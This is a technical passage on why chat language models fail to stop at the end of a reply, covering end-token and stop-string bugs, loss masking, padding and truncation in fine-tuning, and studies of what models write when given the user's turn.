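In January 2025, Unsloth reported that Phi-4 declared endoftext as its end token instead of im_end. The symptom was a harmless but visible im_end at the end of replies. Willison writes in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that he had noticed this in his own experiments. In *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, a commenter asked whether changing the token might disrupt the model. Microsoft replied that it had fine-tuned Phi-4 with im_end, but that the model had seen some endoftext in pretraining, which could cause such problems. After further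 tests, Microsoft accepted the change, which left im_end as the only stop token.

Phi-4 then began generating text past the end of its replies. In *Restore endoftext (100257) as a stop token in generation_config*, gugarosa proposed putting the old stop token back alongside the new one. The description on Hugging Face includes the kind of measurement that the Phi-3 thread lacked. After the reply "The capital of France is Paris.", Phi-4 gave endoftext a probability of 0.72 and im_end 0.27. Greedy decoding therefore picked endoftext every time. Because endoftext was no longer a stop token, the software continued into a new user turn. The reader saw only a stray "user" from that turn's header, followed by unrelated text. The result was the same in two versions of Hugging Face's library and two versions of vLLM, a program for serving models.

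With both tokens on the list, the model would stop at that point with a probability of 0.99, with no change to the model itself. Tests of small models therefore need to measure the probability of every token that could end the reply, not just the one in the template. Someone who checked only im_end would have seen a low probability and wrongly concluded that Phi-4 had not learned to stop.

### What stop strings can and cannot do

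For base models and models with typed labels, developers often use a stop string, such as the "Human:" label in Anthropic's older interface. The software decodes the output as it arrives and searches it for the string.

jpohhhh's *EOS token* describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose template marks turns with typed headings, "### User:" and "### Assistant:". The model's file declared endoftext as the end token, but in conversation the model never seemed to generate it and wrote "infinite" dialogue. This happened because the template puts no end token between one turn and the next heading. The proposed solution was to stop at a new line followed by three hash marks.

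This works unless the reply contains a heading. Three hash marks also start a heading in Markdown, a common way of formatting text, so a reply divided into sections would end before the first one. Likewise, stopping at "User:" would cut short an answer that includes that label in a log file or a scene from a play.

The wrong stop condition can reduce a model's score to zero. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined a cybersecurity test that ended generation at the first new line. That suits a model that answers immediately with a letter, but the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the software stopped it before it answered, and it scored zero. Its score rose to 85.9 percent when Berriche and colleagues let it write until its own end token, gave it enough room to finish reasoning and removed the reasoning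 before scoring. A small reasoning model would fail in the same way, and someone who saw only the empty replies might well blame the model.

The software can match a stop string such as "### User:" only after the model has predicted those tokens and the software has picked them, so the match has no effect on those predictions. The stop string does keep an invented turn out of the stored history, but only if the model labels the turn.

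*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) estimates how much of a model's poor performance can come from not stopping. It tested models that fill a gap in a piece of code, where any extra text makes a correct answer count as wrong. It scored each output twice, once as written and once cut to the number of lines in the correct answer. Cutting raised the scores of base models by 5 to 25 percentage points in most comparisons. In one comparison, the gain was 6.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 6.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. These gains are upper limits, since the length of the correct answer isn't available in a real application. After fine-tuning on examples that ended in the right place, the gains from cutting shrank to 0.7 and 0.4 points, because the models now stopped by themselves.

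*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) found the same contrast with questions from the American bar exam. The original Llama 2 answered a question, then invented new ones, with options and answers, until it reached the token limit. A script made the output usable by looking for the word "Question:" and removing everything after the first answer, but it didn't change the model. Fine-tuning reduced the problem in the model itself. Training can also cause the problem: Sheshadri and colleagues' faulty data taught models to write user turns. If a model has the correct template and correctly encoded tokens but still gives a low probability to every token that could end its reply, the fine-tuning is the next thing to check.

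## Checking what fine-tuning taught the model

Suppose the bicycle shop fine-tunes a small base model on its old conversations, and one of the replies reads "Yes, Thursday at ten is free." For this example to teach the model to stop after its reply, the end-of-turn token must follow the reply in the training text, and the loss mask must not exclude that token.

If the end token counts toward the loss, it adds −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. The model computes p from raw scores for every token in the vocabulary, and the slope of the loss with respect to the end token's score is p − 1. At p = 0.001 the slope is −0.999, close to the steepest it can be, so each training step pushes the score up strongly. At p = 0.99 the slope is only −0.01. A model may therefore learn to stop after little training, then improve slowly as p rises from 0.99 toward 1. If the mask leaves the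 end token out, the slope is zero, and repeating the example doesn't directly train the model to stop.

The training log is unlikely to reveal the problem. In a reply of 200 tokens, the end token is one of 200 terms in the average loss. If the model gave the end token a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.99, the loss on that token would rise from 0.01 to about 1, but the average would rise by only 0.005. If the mask leaves the token out, the average doesn't include it. The loss on the end token is worth logging separately.

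### Ways to lose the end token

The most direct check is to print a few examples just before training, after the program has applied the template, cut long examples and added padding. Many training programs give each token a label, which is the token's ID if it counts toward the loss and −100 if it doesn't. The printout should show the text, ID and label of every token. In each reply the model should learn from, the last token with a label other than −100 should be the end-of-turn token. A short script can count the exceptions.

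Sometimes the end token never enters the training text. Stanford's Alpaca project fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers, and other people reused its training code. The code added an end token to the tokenizer only if the existing value was None, Python's marker for a missing value. One user found that the value was an empty string instead, so the code added nothing. The fine-tuned model never produced an end token, and each answer ran to the length limit. After the user changed the check and trained again, the model produced the token correctly. An empty string is easy to overlook because a program can append it to an answer without raising an error.

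Padding can remove the end-of-sequence token from the loss while leaving it in the text. Training programs process several examples at once and fill up the shorter ones with a padding token. Many base models don't have one, so developers often reuse the end-of-sequence token. The program then labels all padding −100 to exclude it from the loss. If it identifies padding by token ID, it also excludes the real end token after each reply. That token still appears in the text of every example, so reading the text alone won't reveal the problem.

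Whether padding with the end-of-text token causes this fault depends on the template. ChatML closes each turn with im_end, so the model is still trained to stop. In a template like Tülu's, the end-of-text token also closes the assistant's reply, so a program that identifies padding by its token ignores those closing tokens too, and the model gets no training in when to stop. Developers can avoid this by padding with a token that has no other use, or by having the program identify padding by its position.

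If the program truncates every example at 512 tokens, only the longer ones lose their endings. The model still learns to stop after short replies, but the training data contains no reply that ends beyond the limit, so if the model fails to stop, that will probably happen in long answers. Some programs truncate the example first and then add the end token, which teaches the model to stop in the middle of a sentence. Lambert lists training on full sequences among the practical differences between instruction tuning and pretraining, where a program can split a document across batches.

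Finally, the training data may join both parties' lines into one target. Anishvj, in *Help me find out the LLM Model incoherent response?*, describes a small chatbot trained on Taskmaster-1, a public dataset of conversations about tasks such as restaurant bookings. In one reply, the chatbot greeted the user, wrote the user's request for a table for three in San Francisco, asked what kind of food the user liked and suggested restaurants. The lines follow each other with no role labels and often no spaces between them. This suggests that the training program joined the lines of whole conversations and treated the result as the assistant's reply. The thread doesn't confirm this, since its only answer dealt with a warning about decoding settings.

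If the inference is right, the chatbot had learned its data well. In a ten-line conversation with a single end token after the last line, nine line endings lead straight into another line, so a model that can't tell the endings apart should give the end token a probability of about 0.1 at each one. No stop condition would help much, because the model writes nothing at the boundary for the software to stop on.

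Joined lines are worse than a mask that leaves out the end token, because the mask only fails to teach the model anything at that position, while joined lines teach it to keep writing. Sheshadri and colleagues found faulty data of this second kind, with user turns in place of some assistant replies.

### What a small shortfall costs

The earlier calculation for a ten-reply conversation works for any length. If the model samples the end token with probability p at each true boundary, the point where its reply is complete, a conversation with n replies has no run-on with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 20, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, so nearly one conversation in five contains a run-on. For 95 percent of 20-reply conversations to have no run-on, p must be 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.9974, which means one failure in roughly 390 replies.

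The same figures indicate how clean the training data needs to be. If one training reply in 100 runs directly into another line with no end token, and nothing in the text distinguishes that reply from the others, the most accurate probability the model can give the end token is 0.99. An error rate of 1 percent per reply could spoil almost a fifth of 20-reply conversations.

With greedy decoding, a model with p = 0.99 at every boundary never runs on, but an average of 0.99 can include a few bad boundaries. For example, a model might give the end token a probability of 1 at 59 boundaries out of 60, and 0.4 at the other, where a different token has 0.6. Its average is still 0.99, but greedy decoding fails at the bad boundary every time, so only (59/60)²⁰, or 71 percent, of 20-reply conversations are clean, compared with 82 percent under sampling. A tester should therefore look at the lowest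 values of p as well as the mean.

A run-on stays in the history, where the model may imitate it, so a conversation with one failure may soon have several. This doesn't affect pⁿ, which is the chance of no failure at all.

### How little it takes to teach stopping

In an early and unusually direct experiment, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, made a base model answer instructions without training it. They took Llama-2-7B and multiplied its next-token probabilities by those of a tiny hand-written model:

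p_new(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where w is the next token, x is the text so far and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The hand-written model has three rules, each of which adds to or subtracts from a token's score. Adding s to a score multiplies the token's odds against an unaffected token by eˢ.

The first rule raises the score of the end-of-sequence token as the reply gets longer, by 15 points over 250 tokens. The increase is 3 points after 50 tokens, which multiplies the token's odds by about 20, and 9 points after 150 tokens, which multiplies them by about 8,100. Without the other rules, if the base model gave the token odds of 1 to 10,000 after 150 tokens, this rule would raise its probability to about 45 percent.

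The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. The tokens it lowers include the left angle bracket and the vertical bar, which appear in the role tags of the template that Hewitt and colleagues used. Each loses 4 points, which divides its odds by about 55, so the model is much less likely to open another role tag. The third rule lowers the score of any token already in the reply.

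A judge model compared the replies with those of a Llama-2-7B that Hewitt and colleagues had instruction-tuned on 1,030 examples. The base model won 2.4 percent of the comparisons on its own and 24.4 percent with all three rules. Removing the end-token rule lowered the win rate to 10.4 percent, a bigger drop than removing either of the other rules caused. According to a comment in the published code, every reply ended within 250 tokens.

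These results suggest that much of the difference between a base model and a rough assistant is how readily the model stops. But the first rule depends only on a reply's length, so it can cut off a good answer. Hewitt and colleagues also measured which reply the judge preferred and did not count run-ons. Removing the second rule lowered the score by about 8 points, but that rule covers words such as "I" and "should" as well as the role-tag characters, so we don't know how much of the drop was due to role tags.

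Hewitt and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the 1,030 answers alone, leaving each instruction blank. Llama-2-7B trained this way won 43.3 percent of comparisons with the normally tuned version, where 50 percent means equal quality. When they replaced the "user" and "assistant" tags with "A" and "B", the figure was 41.8 percent, so the meaning of the role names seems to matter little. In both cases, the training data had a consistent format and complete answers, each followed by an end token.

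In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 school maths problems whose solutions all end with four hash marks and a number. The models then replied sensibly to quite different requests, but many of their replies still ended with hash marks and a number. A model will probably carry a bad ending into new subjects just as easily.

*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* provides later evidence from ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 1,514 practice questions for training and a separate 200 for testing. Before fine-tuning, both models often repeated a sentence until they reached the token limit. Llama 2 also invented new questions, as described earlier.

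The repetition disappeared after training on one "sample", which probably means seven questions, because the study counts samples per legal domain and there are seven domains. With ten passes through the data and seven examples in each batch, the models would have needed only ten training steps. Fine-tuning also reduced the invented questions, but the study doesn't count them separately.

The study does report how often a script failed to find the model's chosen answer.

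| Training questions per domain | Llama 2 7B, answers not found | Llama 3 8B, answers not found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.72% | 30.47% |
| 1 | 30.98% | 12.50% |
| 10 | 5.34% | 1.60% |
| 20 | 2.47% | 1.60% |
| 225 | 4.99% | 0.73% |

These rates would leave out many run-ons, because the script could usually remove an invented question and recover the answer before it. They also include other kinds of failure, and many of Llama 3's came from repeating the prompt's own wording at the start of its reply. The rates varied widely with the prompt, from 0 to 100 percent for the untrained models.

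Only Llama 2 invented questions, although the two models are almost the same size. This suggests that the difference comes from their earlier training, and the Llama 3 model had already been instruction-tuned. Lambert's classroom exercise, in which a one-billion-parameter model began to stop cleanly after a few hundred steps, is consistent with this. Nobody seems to have measured how p rises in a small model as the number of training examples grows. The experiment would be easy, since it only requires measuring the probability of the end token at a few hundred boundaries after every few training steps.

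Later training can undo what the model has learned. Lambert writes that models can recover from some noise in the instruction data if they go through further training stages. But in Sheshadri and colleagues' case, the later stage introduced the fault, and a later chapter describes preference training that led to wrong-party answers. A developer should therefore measure p again after every stage.

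### Which tokens should count?

Once the end token is in the text, the developer has to decide which other tokens count toward the training loss. The two simplest choices are to count only the assistant's tokens or to count every token.

| Part of the training text | Counts under an assistant-only mask? | Counts with loss on all tokens? | What the model learns to predict if it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
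| User header | No | Yes | That a user turn comes next |
| User's message | No | Yes | What users write |
| End marker after the user's message | No | Yes | Where a user's message ends |
| Assistant header | Usually not | Yes | That an assistant turn comes next |
| Assistant's reply | Yes | Yes | The answer |
| End marker after the reply | Yes, if the mask is correct | Yes | Where the answer ends |

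The last row matters most for run-ons, and it should be the same under both choices. Developers can get it right by following *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, which recommends training on the tokens that the model chose and masking those that came from its environment, such as the output of a search tool. In a chat, the model chooses its words and its end marker, while the software supplies the headers and the user supplies the message.

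Some developers describe their loss masks more precisely than others. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced the Tülu models, computes the loss on the tokens between the assistant tag and the next user tag, which include the end token. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which describes a model trained from scratch in Luganda, a Ugandan language, explicitly includes the assistant's response and the end-of-text marker in the loss. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) excludes user instructions and control tokens. Someone who followed that description and treated the end-of-turn token as a control token would not directly train the model to stop.

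A mask can also exclude every token from the loss. This happens when a program finds the assistant's text using special markers in the chat template, but the template lacks them. *What Broke & Why* warns of a masking bug that silently ruins a fine-tuning run. The formula in *Pearl-Chat* shows how this could happen without an error message. It divides the total loss by the number of tokens included, or by 1 if that number is zero. If the mask excludes every token, the loss is therefore exactly zero and the model learns nothing from it. A loss of zero at the first step is a reason to stop and inspect the labels.

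*Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue models that play a character, counts only the last turn of each conversation toward the training loss in its main experiments. A conversation with five replies then gives the model one example of where to stop instead of five. A developer can recover the other four by turning the conversation into five training examples, each ending at a different reply, a method Lambert calls unrolling.

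The choice of loss mask matters more with packing, which places several short examples in one training sequence. With loss on all tokens, the model also learns to follow the end of one example with the start of the next, which in chat data is usually a system or user header. This does no harm while the stop condition works, but if it fails, the model may go on to write a new conversation, as it was trained to do.

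Three groups of experiments compare loss masks in models of about 1 to 13 billion parameters. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) tested ten loss weights from 0 to 1 for the prompt's tokens in two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. A weight of 0 masks the prompt, as the original Alpaca project did, and a weight of 1 leaves it unmasked. According to a later summary by Chatterjee and colleagues, giving the prompt some weight helped when the training answers were short and made little difference when they were long.

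In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared training with loss on the answers alone to training with loss on both instructions and answers, mainly in Llama-2-7B. On one dataset with long instructions and short answers, including the instructions raised the share of replies that a judge preferred to a reference model's from 4.42 to 9.78 percent. On a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, it made almost no difference (33.06 against 32.94 percent). They attribute the gains to less overfitting, and the models trained with loss on both did predict new answers better while fitting the training answers slightly less well.

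The largest comparison is by Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They used five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, and gave prompts and responses separate weights:

L = −(1/N) · [λₚ · Σ log p(prompt tokens) + λᵣ · Σ log p(response tokens)],

where N is the number of tokens whose weight is not zero. The usual response-only loss has λₚ = 0 and λᵣ = 1, and loss on all tokens sets both to 1. With 35 combinations of weights for each pair of model and dataset, this came to 525 training runs.

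On the average of five benchmarks, the response-only loss was not the best setting for any of the 15 pairs, and loss on all tokens was the best for one. This is weak evidence against either, because with 35 settings to choose from, a particular one will rarely come first. If all the settings were equally good and the winner were random, the response-only loss would fail to win any of the 15 comparisons about 65 percent of the time ((34/35)¹⁵ ≈ 0.647). The size of the differences is better evidence. The best weights improved on the response-only loss by an average of 6.55 percent, with gains ranging from less than 1 percent to about 20 percent. Even this probably overstates the benefit, because Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best weights using the same benchmarks on which they report the gains. The best prompt weight was only weakly related to model size.

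For role confusion, their analysis of probabilities is more useful than the benchmark scores. They compared the average log-probability of prompts and responses before and after tuning. The response-only loss left the probability of responses largely unchanged, except in Mistral-7B, and made the prompts less probable than under the base model. When the loss also gave some weight to the prompts, they became more probable, at least in the Llama and Gemma models. So masking the prompts, as is usual, seems to weaken the model's ability to write user text rather than leave it unchanged.

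Chatterjee and colleagues measured how well the models predicted prompts from a dataset, which doesn't establish that the usual mask prevents invented user turns. To invent a user turn, a model must also open one after its own reply, and none of these experiments counted run-ons. A developer who wants fewer run-ons has no experimental evidence for preferring either mask, as long as the loss includes the end token. The developer can choose based on benchmark results or the model's purpose, since some people deliberately train models to write user turns.

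### Why do some run-ons open another assistant turn?

In Techinix's transcript, Llama 3 wrote one assistant message after another, although its training conversations presumably alternated between user and assistant. The loss mask may explain this. If it excluded user headers throughout fine-tuning, the model got no direct practice writing one, and might open an assistant turn instead when the software failed to stop it. None of the experiments on loss masks tests this hypothesis.

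The hypothesis is incomplete. Under a mask like Tülu's, which starts counting text towards the loss after the assistant tag, the model gets no practice in writing either header, so something else would have to make it favour the assistant's. A different mask could do this. If it left out the user's whole turn but counted the assistant's whole turn, including the header, the model would learn to write only the assistant's header. Repetition could also favour the assistant, whatever the mask. After two assistant turns in a row, a third becomes a more natural continuation, and by the tenth the pattern is very strong. However, repetition doesn't explain the first extra turn.

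The other cases count against the idea that the mask alone determines the next header. If it did, Llama 3 should have behaved the same way for everyone, since everyone had the same faulty stop list, yet at least one person saw it generate new text as the user. Phi-4 also wrote a user header after its answer about Paris. Meta's mask may make one header more likely than the other, but the prompt and the software must matter too.

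Shi and colleagues come close to testing this, since they trained one group of models on user text and the other group not. But they left the template's own tokens, such as the user and assistant tags, out of the loss for both groups, so their comparison concerns the user's words and not the headers. Chatterjee and colleagues found that response-only training makes prompts less probable. This fits the hypothesis, but it also concerns mainly the words in the prompts.

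A proper test would fine-tune four copies of one small base model on the same conversations, one for each combination of including or excluding the user and assistant headers in the loss. The loss would include the end-of-turn token in all four. The tester would then take a few hundred complete replies, add the end-of-turn token to each, and compare the probabilities of the two headers. In ChatML both headers begin with the same marker, so the tester would add that marker too and compare the words "user" and "assistant". The hypothesis predicts that "assistant" will be most likely in the model trained on only the assistant header. If all four models prefer "user", something other than the loss mask must explain Techinix's transcript.

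The second half of this test needs no training and works on any downloaded model. Running it before customers use the model shows what the model would write next if the stop condition failed.

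## What models write when given the user's turn, and whether size helps

Comparing the two headers shows how likely a model is to open a user turn, but not what it would write there. To study that, researchers give a model an open user header and let it continue. The results help with recognising invented turns and judging claims about model size, but they don't measure how often a model continues past its own turn into the user's.

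### Taking the user's turn and being given it

Suppose the bicycle shop's model has just offered the customer ten o'clock on Thursday. The chance that it now opens a user turn of its own is

P(user turn) = P(generation continues) · P(user header | generation continues).

Generation continues if the model doesn't emit its end-of-turn token, or if the software ignores it. In user-turn generation, the tester supplies the end marker and the user header, so the model doesn't have to generate either, and then examines the message that follows. The quality of that message doesn't show how often the model would take the user's turn in normal use, since a model that writes a convincing user message could never do so, and one that writes nonsense could still run on in every reply.

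An early use of the technique was to make training data. *Magpie* (2024) gave the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 a question, an answer and an open user header, so that the model would write the next question in an artificial conversation. It also told the model, in the system message, that the user would be "following up with additional related questions", a hint that the main 2026 test does not give.

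### Eleven models and one open header

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested eight Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models (20 and 120 billion) and GLM-4.7. Each model first answered a question as the assistant. A program then added the answer to the conversation and used an altered template to open a user turn, and the same model wrote the user's message.

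The questions came from five benchmarks. GSM8K has 1,319 school maths problems, IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows precise instructions, and two versions of GPQA contain difficult science questions. A separate test used real conversations from HealthBench, which covers health, and a smaller set called Coval. The program removed the person's last message from each conversation and had the model write a replacement.

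The main measure is the genuine follow-up rate, the share of generated user turns that react to something specific in the conversation. In the bicycle shop example, "Ten is too early for me" would count, but repeating the original question about the squealing brake would not.

The judge's kappa of 0.726 measures its agreement with AI researchers, who labelled packets of 100 conversations without seeing which model wrote the turn or what the judge had decided. They agreed with the judge on 94 percent of a packet with the natural mix of cases and on 87 percent of a packet with many hard cases. Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't measure how well the researchers agreed with each other.

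An earlier judge, a smaller model from the same series, was more lenient. It found genuine follow-ups in 26.6 percent of the real conversations, compared with 18.5 percent for its replacement. Changing the judge hardly affected the rates for the Qwen models, but it lowered the rate for gpt-oss-120b on Coval from 43.0 to 16.1 percent. Comparisons between Qwen sizes are therefore more reliable than comparisons between model families.

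### Eight sizes of Qwen3.5

The table gives accuracy on the maths problems and the genuine follow-up rate under several conditions. In the larger models' names, the number after "A" is how many billion parameters the model uses for each token.

| Qwen3.5 model | Maths accuracy | Follow-ups, maths, greedy | Follow-ups, maths, temperature 1.0 | Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond, temperature 1.0 | Follow-ups, IFBench, temperature 1.0 |
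|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% | 16.2% | 27.7% |
| 2B | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 21.7% |
| 4B | 86.5% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 25.0% |
| 9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 19.7% | 36.0% |
| 27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 35.9% | 30.7% |
| 35B-A3B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 13.3% |
| 122B-A10B | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 25.3% |
| 397B-A17B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 43.7% |

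Accuracy rose with each increase in model size except one, where it stayed the same. With greedy decoding, the follow-up rate on the maths problems was at most 1 percent at every size. A few models did better on other questions. The 9B model reached 13.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, where one of its follow-ups was about how the assistant had found a distance that the question didn't give. The largest model reached 9.7 percent on IFBench.

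Sampling raises the rates a great deal, but they still don't consistently increase with model size. On IFBench, the largest model, at 397B, has the highest rate at 43.7 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for the 9B model and 27.7 percent for the 0.8B model. IFBench has only 300 prompts. If the 9B and 397B models had the same true rate, chance would produce a gap this large about 5 percent of the time, so the difference between them is uncertain. Chance is not a good explanation for the wider gap between the 0.8B and 397B models.

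On the maths problems, however, the 0.8B model wrote genuine follow-ups almost three times as often as the 2B model, and more often than the 4B and 9B models. With 1,319 problems, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

One possible reason is that small models are less certain of the next token. Suppose the most likely user message is a copy of the original question, and a model gives its first word a probability of 0.8. Sampling would then avoid the copy one time in five. A less certain model that gave the same word a probability of 0.6 would avoid the copy twice as often, without understanding users any better.

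The 0.8B model's results on GPQA Diamond fit this explanation. Its rate was 0.5 percent with greedy decoding, 32.3 percent at a temperature of 0.7 and 16.2 percent at 1.0. Sampling at 0.7 may have stopped the model from copying, while the added randomness at 1.0 may have made its messages incoherent. Nobody has checked this against the token probabilities.

### How each family fails

Shekkizhar and colleagues also had the judge sort the generated turns by type. These are the main types for the five benchmarks combined, with greedy decoding.

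| What the model wrote as the user | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier question again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| The assistant's answer again, or a continuation of it | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Planning, in the assistant's voice | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| Almost nothing | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| A plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

In one example, a Qwen model correctly calculated how many arm-wrestling matches a man had lost, then copied the problem character for character in the user's turn. The gpt-oss model used the user's turn to check that its own answer had the required format, and included the marker that normally introduces its private reasoning. GLM-4.7 wrote a résumé in the assistant's turn, then explained in the user's turn how one might plan it.

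The percentages are less reliable than the follow-up rates. The judge agreed with people on the type of turn only 58.5 percent of the time (kappa 0.481). The Qwen column covers 5,612 turns, exactly two models' worth of prompts, so it probably describes two of the large models. Shekkizhar and colleagues say the smaller ones also mostly restated the question, but give no separate breakdown for them.

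The judge also accepted as genuine a user turn in which gpt-oss-120b continued solving a chemistry problem, again starting with its marker for private reasoning. The text meets the definition because it builds on the assistant's answer, but it doesn't sound like a user. The two gpt-oss models' rates on GPQA Diamond, 17 and 21 percent, may therefore include a good deal of text in the assistant's voice.

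These types suggest what to look for when a stop condition is faulty. A Qwen model that keeps generating past its turn with greedy decoding would probably repeat the user's question and answer it again, and might continue this loop until it reached the length limit. This would look like ordinary repetition on the screen, because the user header in the middle would be visible only in the raw tokens. With gpt-oss or GLM-4.7, the invented user turn might sound so much like the assistant that a search for customer-like text would miss it. Techinix's Llama 3 transcript had the opposite mismatch, with messages under assistant headers that sounded like a user's, so the header and the voice need separate checks.

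### Cutting the answer short

A low rate could mean that the assistant's answer doesn't affect what the model writes, or that the answer contains nothing to react to. To tell these apart, Shekkizhar and colleagues deleted the last quarter of each answer, or the last 25 tokens if that was more. A person who received an unfinished calculation would probably ask for the rest.

GLM-4.7's follow-up rate on the maths problems rose from 1.0 to 55.0 percent, with messages such as "Complete your answer." The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.0 to 24.2 percent. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at zero, and the 397B model rose from 0.8 to 4.9 percent. The Qwen models seem to repeat the question whatever the assistant has written.

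The result for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond is harder to interpret because the paper gives two different rates for complete answers, 1.0 percent in the truncation table and 20.7 percent in the main results. The rate after the cut is 18.7 percent, so the cut either raised the rate greatly or barely changed it, depending on which figure is right.

In a related test, the program added a question such as "What do you think?" to the end of the answer. On IFBench this raised the rate for gpt-oss-120b from 1.3 to 25.7 percent. It changed the text of 99 percent of GLM-4.7's user turns but hardly affected how many were genuine. Qwen3.5-27B wrote the same user turn as before in almost 94 percent of cases. The smallest model in either set of results has 20 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether a small model detects that an answer is incomplete.

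### Did the user header mean "new question"?

Developers often fine-tune chat models on single exchanges of one question and one answer. In such data, a user header always introduces a new request, never a reaction to an earlier answer. A model that writes a new question after the header would then be following its training, and a low follow-up rate would be weak evidence of how well it understands conversation.

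Shekkizhar and colleagues accept much of this. They had no access to any model's fine-tuning data, and they think their measure should detect, among other things, a habit learned from single exchanges. But they argue that the template can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen3.5 models share the same template and their rates under greedy decoding still range from 0 to about 15 percent. They also note that the rates were much higher in real conversations.

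The unmodified 2B model wrote genuine follow-ups in 36.7 percent of cases on HealthBench and 19.4 percent on Coval, where the history came from real conversations, but in only 1 or 2 percent on IFBench and GPQA Diamond. The header was the same in each case, so the header alone evidently doesn't cause the model to write a new question.

The types of failure also fit the objection poorly. If the header meant "new question", Qwen's user turns should contain new questions, but the judge put only 1.4 percent of them in that category, and they were overwhelmingly copies of the old question. This evidence isn't decisive, because a model might treat the header as the start of a new conversation and copy the old question for lack of a new topic.

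The objection does establish that the rate describes behaviour under particular conditions. A model could represent the conversation well internally and still have a copy of the question as its top prediction. For a practical test of a small model, conversation histories with several real exchanges are more informative than isolated exam questions.

### Changing a 2B model's user turns without training on them

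Shekkizhar and colleagues then tried to raise the rate in Qwen3.5-2B with CollabLLM, which rewards an assistant's reply according to how well the conversation goes afterwards. They expanded 200 hard maths problems into about 5,000 examples of around five turns each. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning, with the loss computed only on the assistant's turns, and another by reinforcement learning, with rewards for its own simulated conversations.

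| Qwen3.5-2B version | Maths accuracy | Follow-ups, IFBench | Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond | Follow-ups, HealthBench | Follow-ups, Coval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% | 19.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 45.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% | 29.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect, but it reduced maths accuracy to slightly below that of the original 0.8B model. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the model lost earlier skills or overfitted to the small dataset. Reinforcement learning preserved accuracy but produced smaller gains.

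Neither version was trained to write user turns. Part of the increase could have come from the assistant's answers, since on IFBench and GPQA Diamond each version responded to its own answers. If the training made the model end its answers with a question, a reaction would be easier to write. On HealthBench and Coval, the answers were the same for every version, and supervised fine-tuning still added 18 and 26 percentage points. So training a small model only on the assistant's words can considerably change what it writes as the user.

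This experiment changed the 2B model's IFBench result more than increasing model size from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters did with greedy decoding. However, it tested only one model, with one run of each method, and Shekkizhar and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also didn't check whether either version became more likely to run on.

### Training small models to be the user

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models specifically to write the user's side. They trained on the people's messages from about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT, which reverses the usual loss mask. Each example included a short summary of what the person wanted. A new special token marked where the person left the conversation.

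The resulting models are UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b. Both started from base versions of Llama, because those gave better results than chat-tuned ones. For the larger model, Naous and colleagues name the Llama 3 base model, while Microsoft's *UserLM-8b model card* lists Llama 3.1, so anyone repeating the training would need to find out which is correct first.

One of the measures is perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model gives to each of N tokens that real users wrote. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The results below are for conversations from a dataset that no UserLM was trained on, with the summary of the person's aim in the prompt.

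| Model | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuned Llama, told to act as a user | 20.80 | 36.29 |
| UserLM | 10.33 | 7.42 |

The larger model predicted real users better among the models trained on users' messages, but worse among the chat-tuned models. Naous and colleagues also trained UserLM versions from the chat-tuned models, and the 1B version again did better than the 8B one, with a perplexity of 18.45 compared with 27.25. Perhaps the larger model had learned the assistant's style more thoroughly and was harder to retrain to write as a user.

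A similar pattern appeared in a test of whether a model stays in the user's role. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A model that then gives an answer has slipped back into the assistant's role. Across 2,000 questions, the chat-tuned 1B model stayed in the user's role 77.6 percent of the time and the 8B model 63.3 percent. GPT-4o did so only 38.9 percent of the time, compared with 80.2 percent for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. UserLM-1b reached 91.3 percent and UserLM-8b 94.0 percent.

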